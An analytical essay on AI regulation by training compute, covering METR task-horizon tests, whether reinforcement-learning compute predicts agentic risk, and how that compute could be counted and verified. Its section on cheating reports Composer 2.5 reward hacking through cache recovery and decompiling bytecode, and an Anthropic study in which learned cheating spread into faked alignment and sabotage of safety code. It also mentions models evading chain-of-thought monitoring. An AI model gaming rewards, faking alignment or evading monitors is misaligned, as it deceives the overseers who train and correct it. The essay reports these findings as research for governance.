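1. Who tests. The LessWrong post reports that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Outside review can change the picture. METR (2026), after reviewing Anthropic's argument about automated research in its February 2026 risk report, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But METR doesn't promise to test every notable model, and its list of recent models without a published horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A law that waited for METR's figure would depend on a nonprofit's schedule. Requiring developers to obtain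 a test from an approved evaluator would avoid this.

2. At what point in development. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level and during development at its Critical level. A test only before release would miss an agent that the company uses internally. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so it could not repeat the full test after every training update. The law could call for one before the first large internal use, another before release, and a new one after a set amount of further training or a major change in tools. Even then, a developer might learn that the law applies only after paying for most of the training.

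3. Which tasks. METR's note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An eight-hour limit on software tasks and an eight-hour limit on office work would therefore cover very different models. The evaluator also has to keep tasks private, or developers could train on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving those out reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, according to METR (2026) in an analysis of its modelling assumptions, although the high scores behind that difference seemed legitimate.

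4. Whose working time. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. The statute should specify the workers' skill and how well they know the project, and whether a "day" or a "month" means working time. It also needs a rule for tasks without measured times. METR (2026), on releasing its current set, had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

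5. Which tools and what budget. A weak scaffold or a small token limit can make a capable agent look harmless. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and a law could require at least the budget that a well-funded user could afford. It would also have to say how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Counting them as failures gives a fair measure of honest work, but an agent that finds a way around its scoring system may be showing the kind of ability the law is concerned about.

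6. Which success rate. The agent in the worked example would exceed an eight-hour limit at 50% and fall well short of it at 80%. At 20%, its horizon would be about 79 hours. A low rate would suit a law aimed at misuse, and a high rate one aimed at unsupervised work. But METR fits the whole curve with only two parameters, so its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one, and its author considers horizons at 99% impossible to estimate without far more and better tasks.

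7. Whether the estimate or one of its bounds counts. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the limit were eight hours, the model would be outside the law on the central estimate or the lower bound and inside it on the upper bound. Using the lower bound protects developers from duties based on a lucky result, but gives them a reason to prefer small, imprecise tests. Using the upper bound gives them a reason to pay for more tasks, since a narrower interval could take them out of the law. OpenAI applied something like the upper-bound approach to itself before it designated Astra as Critical, when OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That standard is easier to accept for a duty to notify and test further than for the halt that the LessWrong post proposes.

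## Does reinforcement-learning compute track agentic risk better than total compute?

Giving reinforcement-learning compute a higher weight or a separate threshold assumes that regulators can judge a model's danger better if they know how much reinforcement learning it received, rather than only its total compute. The evidence partly supports this. Reinforcement learning makes models much better at long tasks, but the gain per operation depends so heavily on the base model, the practice tasks and the method that two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different agents. Evidence about dangerous behaviour is more limited, and some of it suggests that the behaviour comes from pre-training.

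### Early gains per operation

The claim was first based on results from a few models from 2024 and early 2025. One was R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of this training, according to the 2025 article by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives. The article estimated that the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. Another was OpenAI's o1, which scored 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. It also improved on GPQA Diamond.

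R1-Zero's reinforcement learning may have used much less than a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of pre-training. That appears to be a share of chip time, and chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning because generating rollouts uses them less fully. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers reach 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pre-training. At the middle of both ranges, 3.75% of the hours comes to just under 2% of the operations. A fifth would be right only if the chips had worked more than five times as fast in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. The best-known example of the gain per operation is therefore uncertain by a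 factor of about ten, and the case for giving reinforcement-learning compute extra weight is stronger if the lower figure is right.

Both results come from mathematics, where a computer can check every answer, and from models that had previously received little reinforcement learning. They don't show how much an agent that already works would gain from more training.

A 2026 comparison comes closer to agentic work. Cursor, which makes programming software, built two agents, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on the same open model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the newer agent trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 61.7% for Composer 2 and almost level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 69.4%. On the harder tasks in Cursor's own benchmark,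 the score rose from 52.2% to 63.2%. Because the base model stayed the same, the improvement must come from what Cursor did afterwards. But Cursor also introduced new learning methods and more complex practice environments, so the improvement can't all be due to compute.

Cursor devoted 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the base model's share, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. OpenAI, by comparison, probably added less than a tenth of the base model's compute to make o1. Cursor's ratio would be 17 times the EU's limit for modifying another company's model, which is one-third of the original model's compute. The argument for treating reinforcement-learning compute differently began with training that was powerful but barely noticeable in total compute, whereas training on Cursor's scale would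 be easy to see in the total.

### How large the share has become

According to the 2025 joint article, reasoning training could soon take up most of the compute used to train frontier models if it keeps growing tenfold every three to five months. Going from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount takes two tenfold increases, or six to ten months at that rate.

xAI seems to have reached that point on schedule. In July 2025, ten months after OpenAI announced o1, it launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord includes the chart in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the essay version of the paper behind the scaling estimate given earlier. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. DeepSeek was further behind, as its post-training budget for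 V3.2 was somewhat more than 10% of the model's pre-training cost.

Evidence from 2026 fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it. In the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed the preceding months' major capability gains to growing reinforcement-learning compute. In November, Lambert (2026) compared full-scale post-training to pre-training at the start of 2023, when cost was putting pre-training out of most researchers' reach (*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Neither source gives reinforcement learning's share of compute. Cursor's 85% is a majority, but it includes continued pre-training on code, and Cursor doesn't report reinforcement learning separately.

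The growth rate can't have lasted. If reinforcement-learning compute had kept growing tenfold every five months after matching pre-training compute in July 2025, it would have reached about 2,500 times pre-training compute by December 2026. Ord notes that after parity, each tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by at least 5.5.

Developers may also have good reasons to devote less than half of their training compute to reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning in a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives pre-training the largest share and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. Chess puzzles and simplified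 equations are weak evidence about commercial agents, and xAI evidently chose a higher share.

Counting reinforcement-learning compute separately is useful only if developers devote different shares of their compute to it. If every company put 30% of its compute into reinforcement learning, ranking models by either total or reinforcement-learning compute would give the same order, and regulators would learn nothing from having both figures. At present the shares seem to range from around a tenth to well over a half, so a separate count could help.

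There is also new evidence that total compute tracks agentic risk poorly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. If that figure covers every stage that California counts, most of those models were individually below the state's limit, while GPT-4.5, a weaker model from early 2025, was above it. Anthropic would still be covered if even one of its models passed the limit. But Anthropic credits better algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. Better algorithms reduce the compute that any stage needs, so a limit on reinforcement-learning operations would also go out of date.

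### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest published study of how scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

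R is the score after reinforcement-learning compute C, R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

The value of an operation falls fast along such a curve. With B at 2, close to the figure for their best method, a developer gets 50% of the possible gain from the first Cmid of compute, 80% by twice that amount, 94% by four times and 98% by eight times. Going from four times to eight times adds only about 4% of the possible gain, so each operation in that stretch contributes roughly one forty-sixth as much as an operation in the first Cmid.

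The ceiling depends on choices that a count of operations doesn't capture. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem. A larger model with 16 expert sub-networks beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Both results are for a fixed set of problems, whereas Cursor avoided a plateau in Composer 2.5 by selecting and generating harder tasks as the agent improved.

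Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the levelling-off also occurs in other kinds of work. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Predictions were accurate for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning, which are the skills an agent needs. A regulator who knew exactly how much reinforcement learning a model had received would therefore predict its agentic skill less reliably than its mathematical skill.

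### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord bases his pessimistic view of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's charts. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts showing the model's AIME accuracy rising with training compute and with thinking time. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more training and from about 20% to 80% with more thinking. The training line is half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 agrees fairly well, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

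According to two older estimates, a thousandfold increase in thinking compute is worth about a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, so six instead of three, which gives the millionfold figure cited earlier.

The early results for R1-Zero and o1 are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning began from such a small base that OpenAI could multiply it by thousands and get the first gains with little change in total cost. Ord's argument concerns later increases, and in October 2025 he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at low cost. On his view, giving reinforcement-learning compute extra weight made sense for the models of 2024 but would overstate the ability of models trained with far more of it.

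In a discussion of the essay, Ord offered a partial explanation for the shallow slope. Models write longer attempts as reinforcement learning proceeds. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, so a model may be learning as much from each step as before, but using more compute to do it. This matters to someone trying to make training cheaper, but it doesn't help a regulator who counts operations, because each operation still adds less.

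A reply to Ord that matters more to a regulator is that reinforcement learning can build particular skills even if it adds little general ability. A regulator worried about hacking needs to know about that one skill, not an average over many, which can hide sudden changes. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discussed this with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten, described models that jump from passing a task 0.5% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, with the jumps on dozens of tasks blending into what looks like steady progress. These figures come from 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, in which all three researchers try to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than the field expected a year earlier.

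Ord expected gains from longer thinking to continue, so progress in 2026 doesn't settle the argument. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that longer thinking, mostly in models that learned it through reinforcement learning, has probably sped up AI progress. Some models now keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had for one during training. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. It also makes every count of training operations a weaker measure of risk, because users can buy the extra ability after the developer has finished counting.

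### Base models and practice tasks

Pre-training turns out to predict a good deal of what reinforcement learning achieves. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning and summarised them in one equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log Cref)

L is the base model's error in predicting human chess moves, N is its number of parameters, and T is its number of training tokens. C is the reinforcement-learning compute, and Cref is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level a model reaches at the reference amount. The second sets how much each further tenfold increase in C adds, and g is larger for models pre-trained on more data. The rank correlation between a base model's prediction error and its score after reinforcement learning had an absolute value of 0.93 at small amounts of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at large ones. The base model's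 quality was therefore a better guide to the result after more reinforcement learning.

The same holds for at least one real programming agent. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's prediction error before reinforcement learning improved the resulting agent.

This suggests that a weighted total is the wrong measure. It adds pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute, but in the chess equation the value of reinforcement learning rises with pre-training, so the two partly multiply, and no single weight w can reproduce that. A regulator could do better by considering both figures instead of combining them. The reinforcement-learning figure alone would be worse than the plain total whenever it ranked a weak model with a lot of reinforcement learning above a strong model with little.

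Some of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning also comes from mid-training, a stage between ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning in which developers train a model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave this stage unusual emphasis in the conversation with Patel, estimating that it alone brings a model about 80% of the way to the finished version. The estimate was spoken, with no published experiment behind it. But if it is even roughly right, most of the gain comes from next-token prediction, which would still be counted at the ordinary rate if reinforcement learning had a special one.

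Practice tasks matter as much as the base model. Cheng and colleagues gave the Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google identical reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its performance on code, but not on everything else. All of these runs would have nearly the same operation count.

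The chess study's finding on looking ahead may be the most relevant to agents. Reinforcement learning made the models consider more candidate moves and choose better among them, but they searched to about the same depth and still had trouble with lines of more than five moves. By contrast, Cursor reports that Composer 2.5, which it trained on long programming tasks, keeps to its goal through hundreds of tool calls. Small chess models may be a poor guide to how agents behave. Reinforcement learning may also help agents with longer tasks only when the training tasks are themselves long, in which case the length of those tasks would be a better warning sign than the compute spent on them.

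### Cheating and wider misbehaviour

A more capable agent can do more harm if someone misuses it. Reinforcement learning might also make a model more likely to do harm unprompted, which would be a separate reason to weight its compute more heavily. The main mechanism is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

Composer 2.5 cheated in increasingly inventive ways as it improved. Many of its practice tasks asked it to rewrite a feature that an earlier agent had deleted from a working program. In one case it found a leftover cache file from a Python type checker, worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with automated monitoring and took them as a sign that large-scale reinforcement learning needs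 increasing care. It published no rates, so we can't tell from its account whether cheating rises with compute or only with skill. Cheating in these ways requires skill at reverse engineering, which is also why the episode would interest a regulator concerned about hacking.

Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to cheat can also make it misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the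 other misbehaviour disappeared. The two kinds of run used much the same reinforcement learning, yet the change in instructions made one model far more dangerous than the other. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce misalignment, but it gives little support for using the number of operations to measure that risk.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to correct bad behaviour. During the Composer 2.5 run, Cursor inserted short hints at the point where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. The compute used for this counts toward the same total as the compute used to teach the model to decompile bytecode.

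At least one ability that makes models harder to control seems to come mainly from pre-training. Many developers monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and a model that can think through a difficult plan without writing anything down can evade this monitoring. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pre-training. A rule that gave reinforcement learning ten times the weight of pre-training would rank two models in the wrong order on this danger if the one with better pre-training had received less reinforcement learning.

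### Risks that rest on knowledge

A model needs hardly any autonomy to help with biological weapons. Such help depends mainly on knowledge of facts, protocols and the likely reasons a procedure went wrong.

Reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach facts. A model trained on next-token prediction can learn from every word of a textbook, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then find out only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. O'Neill said in the conversation with Patel that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights very little, which protects what the model already knows but limits how much new knowledge it can take in.

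However, o1 gained 29 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which tests biology, chemistry and physics. Reinforcement learning can evidently help a model use scientific knowledge it already has, and an attacker would benefit from better troubleshooting as well as more facts. But some of o1's gain came from longer thinking, and Cheng and colleagues found that, on the same test, a Qwen model trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions outscored the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning. A weighted rule would still count that kind of supervised fine-tuning at the ordinary rate.

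Hacking, by contrast, is well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an exploit worked and the attacker must get many steps right in a row. This supports the earlier case for giving reinforcement-learning compute extra weight in rules about cyberattacks. For biological risk, pre-training data is probably a better guide, which was also the idea behind the separate threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. The difference between the two risks will shrink if people start using agents to run laboratory equipment or biological design software, because the agent would then need both biological knowledge and the ability to carry out a long plan.

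### Comparing task horizons with training compute

These studies report scores on mathematics, chess, code and science questions, but none measures a task horizon. Comparing horizons with reinforcement-learning compute would test the claim directly, but outsiders can't do this well today. METR publishes horizons for many models, but most developers keep their reinforcement-learning compute secret, and the two published figures for R1-Zero differ by a factor of five before any adjustment for chip speed.

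With the data, the basic comparison would be simple. Let h be the horizon, P the pre-training compute and R the reinforcement-learning compute. One model of the data uses the plain total:

log h = a + b × log(P + R)

Another keeps the two apart and lets each affect the other:

log h = a + b × log P + c × log R + d × (log P × log R)

The second version has more numbers to adjust, so it may fit past AI models more closely without being more accurate. A fair test compares how well the two versions predict AI models that were not used in the fitting. If the second predicts them much better, regulators have reason to collect R separately. Whether they should also add w × R to a total depends on whether a third version, with log(P + w × R), predicts nearly as well.

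Comparing released models would not be enough, because newer models have more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, better algorithms and better tools all at once, and a regression could easily attribute the effect of one to another. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty, which is too wide to detect a doubling caused by extra reinforcement learning.

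A developer could avoid most of these problems by saving copies of a model at several points during reinforcement learning and having METR or another evaluator test each copy on the same tasks, with the same tools and token limits. All the copies would then share the same pre-training, and much of the error from the choice of tasks would cancel out. Testing five copies of each of four base models of different sizes would require 20 evaluations. At one to two weeks each, these would take five to nine months in sequence, or much less in parallel.

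The developer would also have to break down its compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* recommends that researchers report how they divided the total among model size, rollouts, model updates and scoring, since the same amount of compute allows fewer rollouts or updates for a larger model. The developer should also report synthetic reasoning data from mid-training and the length of the practice tasks, because either might explain a longer horizon better than R does.

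The evaluator could also test each copy for risk by having it try to break into a simulated network, do tasks that offer obvious chances to cheat, and answer questions about biological protocols. If hacking success and the rate of cheating rose steadily with R while biology scores hardly changed, that would justify an RL weight in a law about cyberattacks or loss of control, and a different measure for biology. If cheating depended mostly on the training instructions, as in Anthropic's experiment, no weight would capture it, and regulators would have to ask developers how they trained the model as well as how much.

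## Can reinforcement-learning compute be counted and verified?

Both an RL weight and a separate threshold require a figure for reinforcement-learning compute alone. Developers can produce one, but its size depends heavily on what the rule counts. Outsiders can check a company's total chip use fairly well, but they have much more trouble checking how much of it went into reinforcement learning.

### What one run contains

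A developer has to generate rollouts, score them and update the weights, and also run the environments in which an agent works, such as a copy of a program with its tests. The developer may also train a reward model before or during the run, and may abandon whole runs that go badly.

Take a model with 10^11 active parameters that generates 10^12 tokens of rollouts. The developer trains on a quarter of them and throws the rest away. At two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass and six in a full training pass, the run takes:

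Generation: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Updates: 6 × 10^11 × (2.5 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Scoring: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The scoring line assumes that a second model of the same size reads every token once. A scoring model that writes out its reasoning first would use more compute, and automatic tests would use almost none.

A rule that counts only updates gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for this run. Adding generation gives 3.5 × 10^23, and adding scoring as well gives 5.5 × 10^23. The gap can be far wider. Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The system used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

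The table compares their recommendations with the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

| Item | FLOP in the example | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | 1.5 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts, including rejected ones | 2 × 10^23 | Counts if treated as private synthetic data | Counts |
| Running a scoring model | 2 × 10^23 | No specific rule | Counts |
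| Training the scoring model | Not included | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other |
| Running task environments | Very little | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Abandoned runs | Not included | Excluded if they only taught the staff something | Excluded |

The Commission doesn't mention rollouts, but they fit its description of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Its exclusion for reward models covers the compute used to train them but not to run them. The general rule that providers should count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities suggests including scoring, which gives a figure of 5.5 × 10^23, though a provider could still argue for leaving it out and reporting 3.5 × 10^23.

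The Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" toward its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. A provider could argue that generating rollouts contributes only indirectly. The same run might therefore have a different compute total under each EU threshold.

In unclear cases, Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts count because the current model generates them, and running a frozen preference model to score them also counts. If the developer instead scores a stored set of answers that it could reuse to train other models, they treat the set as a dataset and exclude the compute that went into it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act's own recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count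 towards training compute.

Abandoned runs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer completes five reinforcement-learning runs and releases the best model. The Joint Research Centre study's approach doesn't count the other four. But selecting among runs is much like selecting among samples, and the Commission counts rejected samples.

Operation counts also provide little information about environments, which run largely on ordinary processors. The joint article by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developer used models to generate entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring guides. This work affects what an agent learns, but existing rules for counting FLOP don't clearly cover it.

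### How much the definition matters

Suppose this is the model from the opening example, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. Its unweighted total is 9.15, 9.35 or 9.55 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on what counts as reinforcement learning. All three totals are under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of definition has no legal effect.

An RL weight of 5 multiplies the differences between ways of counting RL compute. The totals become 9.75 × 10^24, 1.075 × 10^25 and 1.175 × 10^25, so the law would now cover the model only if generation, and not just updates, counts as reinforcement learning.

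Existing tolerances are too loose for a weighted rule. The Commission's 30% margin of error comes to about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP on a total of 9.55 × 10^24, five times the largest figure for the reinforcement-learning stage. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it, and reinforcement learning is at most 6% here. Both allowances make sense for an unweighted total, since a small stage can't change it much. A weighted rule would need a separate estimate of reinforcement-learning compute, with its own margin of error.

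### Estimating from tokens or from chips

A developer can calculate reinforcement-learning compute from parameters and tokens by giving each kind of work its own term:

C(RL) = 2 × P × T(generated) + 6 × P × T(trained) + 2 × S × T(scored)

P is the number of active parameters in the model, S is the number in the scoring model, and each T is a number of tokens. If the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added parameters, the factor of six falls to about four.

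These formulas leave out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones and uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues find that the simple formula came within about 6% of a detailed calculation. They recommend more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to sequences above 100,000 tokens. An agent working on a long task can produce a record that long, so the simple formula may undercount the compute used in the reinforcement learning that regulators care about most.

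The hardware method can be used without knowing the training method, but it depends on the share of peak speed that the chips reached, which is hard to guess for reinforcement learning. If Nvidia H100 chips ran at 10% of peak speed, within the range that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the 2 × 10^23 FLOP of generation would take about 560,000 chip-hours. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its worked examples, would calculate 10^24 FLOP, five times the actual amount.

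Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates and use their average. (The main text specifies the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, which makes little difference unless the estimates are far apart.) Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is good agreement for a threshold that regulators set in powers of ten. But the comparison covered whole models, and most of their compute went into pre-training, so it gives little assurance that the methods would agree on reinforcement-learning compute alone.

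Only the token method can separate the stages, and it uses details of architecture and data that companies consider secret. The hardware method protects those secrets but can't show which technique used which operations. Chips may alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, and if two processes share a chip, current software can't measure how much of it each one used. A developer could keep separate chips for reinforcement learning, but moving data between the groups might slow the work. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques. Counting one technique at a higher rate would also require separating its compute from the rest.

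### What an outsider can check

European regulators can already request and compare documents. Erben and colleagues suggest treating estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. Leaving out the reinforcement-learning stage in the example would change the total by only 6%, which is too little for any comparison of totals to detect.

Another of their suggestions is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which could reveal a hidden pre-training run. This works badly for reasoning models, whose main appeal is performing unusually well for their compute. OpenAI's o1 would probably have prompted an investigation even if the company had reported all the compute used to train it.

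Cloud companies can help more, because their billing records show how many chips a customer rented, in what configuration and for how long. These records give an upper limit on the compute a training run could have used. They are less useful as independent evidence when the AI developer and the cloud company are the same firm. Around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad.

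Researchers have begun testing whether an inspector could tell what a chip is doing without trusting its owner. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. They used the chips' built-in readings of power, temperature and memory, so an operator who could forge those readings would defeat the method.

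These detectors work because training includes a backward pass and an update to the weights, while inference and rollout generation include neither. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't record any reinforcement learning, but their detector would probably label rollout generation as inference, because the chip does the same work as when it answers a customer. Running a frozen scoring model would look the same. In the example, those two activities make up 73% of the operations, so an inspector could identify every chip that was updating weights and still miss that share of the reinforcement-learning compute.

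A company with a popular chatbot could hide rollouts among its large volume of real inference. It might not need to, since it can train on answers it has already given to customers. The Commission's wording seems to count the forward passes that produced those answers if the company keeps the data private, although the company would have run them anyway.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the inspector records the chip's supply current during permitted work, then investigates anything that departs from that recording. In Kimpson's tests, this caught nearly all the hidden training without needing any examples of it. However, the tests used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and an operator who trains secretly while the inspector makes the reference recording can blind the monitor without setting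 off an alarm. The method may also miss reinforcement learning if the operator has declared inference, because rollouts may match that declaration.

The difficulty may spread beyond reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference converge, the distinction between them may become unreliable for governance. It mentions special hardware that could prove certain operations did not take place, but the design is still at an early stage.

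Changes to a model's weights might provide a better clue. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose detecting ordinary training by watching for repeated changes to weights in a chip's memory, which they think could be feasible within three years. The method might also detect rollout generation, because a developer has to keep loading updated weights onto the chips that generate rollouts, whereas a chip that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. The developer could respond by loading new weights less often, though the training would suffer somewhat.

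An inspector could also ask the developer to save copies of the model during training and then re-run a random sample of its rollouts. Kimpson cites related work in which re-running declared work greatly reduced the amount of compute an operator could be hiding. Re-running a sample can confirm that the declared rollouts are real, but it can't show that there were no others. From the 2.5 × 10^11 tokens used for updates, the inspector can infer at least 5 × 10^22 FLOP of generation. The true figure is four times higher, but the rejected rollouts that make up the difference don't appear in the final training data.

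### Calling it data generation

The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested for physically disguising training cut training speed by 28 to 69%. But a developer can relabel reinforcement learning on paper without losing any speed, and a higher RL weight increases the incentive to do so.

The developer could describe its rollouts as synthetic data that happens to come from its own model. If it moves G operations from the reinforcement-learning category to the ordinary one, its counted total falls by

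(w − 1) × G

The table applies this to the example, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and automatic tests instead of the scoring model. Reinforcement learning then takes 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, including 2 × 10^23 for generation.

| RL weight | Total with generation counted as RL | Total with generation counted as data | Reduction from relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.35 × 10^24 | 9.35 × 10^24 | none |
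| 5 | 1.075 × 10^25 | 9.95 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 40 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.52 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |

At a weight of 5, relabelling alone takes the model below the EU's limit. At 10 it doesn't, but the developer could also use supervised fine-tuning to train on the model's best attempts. All the compute would then count at the ordinary rate, and the total would return to 9.35 × 10^24.

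The Commission already counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling when the weight is 1. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because nobody may be able to distinguish it from other public data. A developer could therefore publish its rollouts and leave out the compute that generated them. In the example, this leaves out 2 × 10^23 FLOP at a weight of 1, which is hardly enough to justify giving useful training data to competitors. A weight of 10 raises the omitted amount to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives the developer more reason to publish.

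A weighted rule could adopt the test proposed by Erben and colleagues, under which data that depends on the model's current state would count as reinforcement learning, whatever the developer calls it. To apply this test, a regulator would need records of which model version generated which data. But a developer could generate attempts with a slightly older version, or with a sister model, and argue that the data was reusable.

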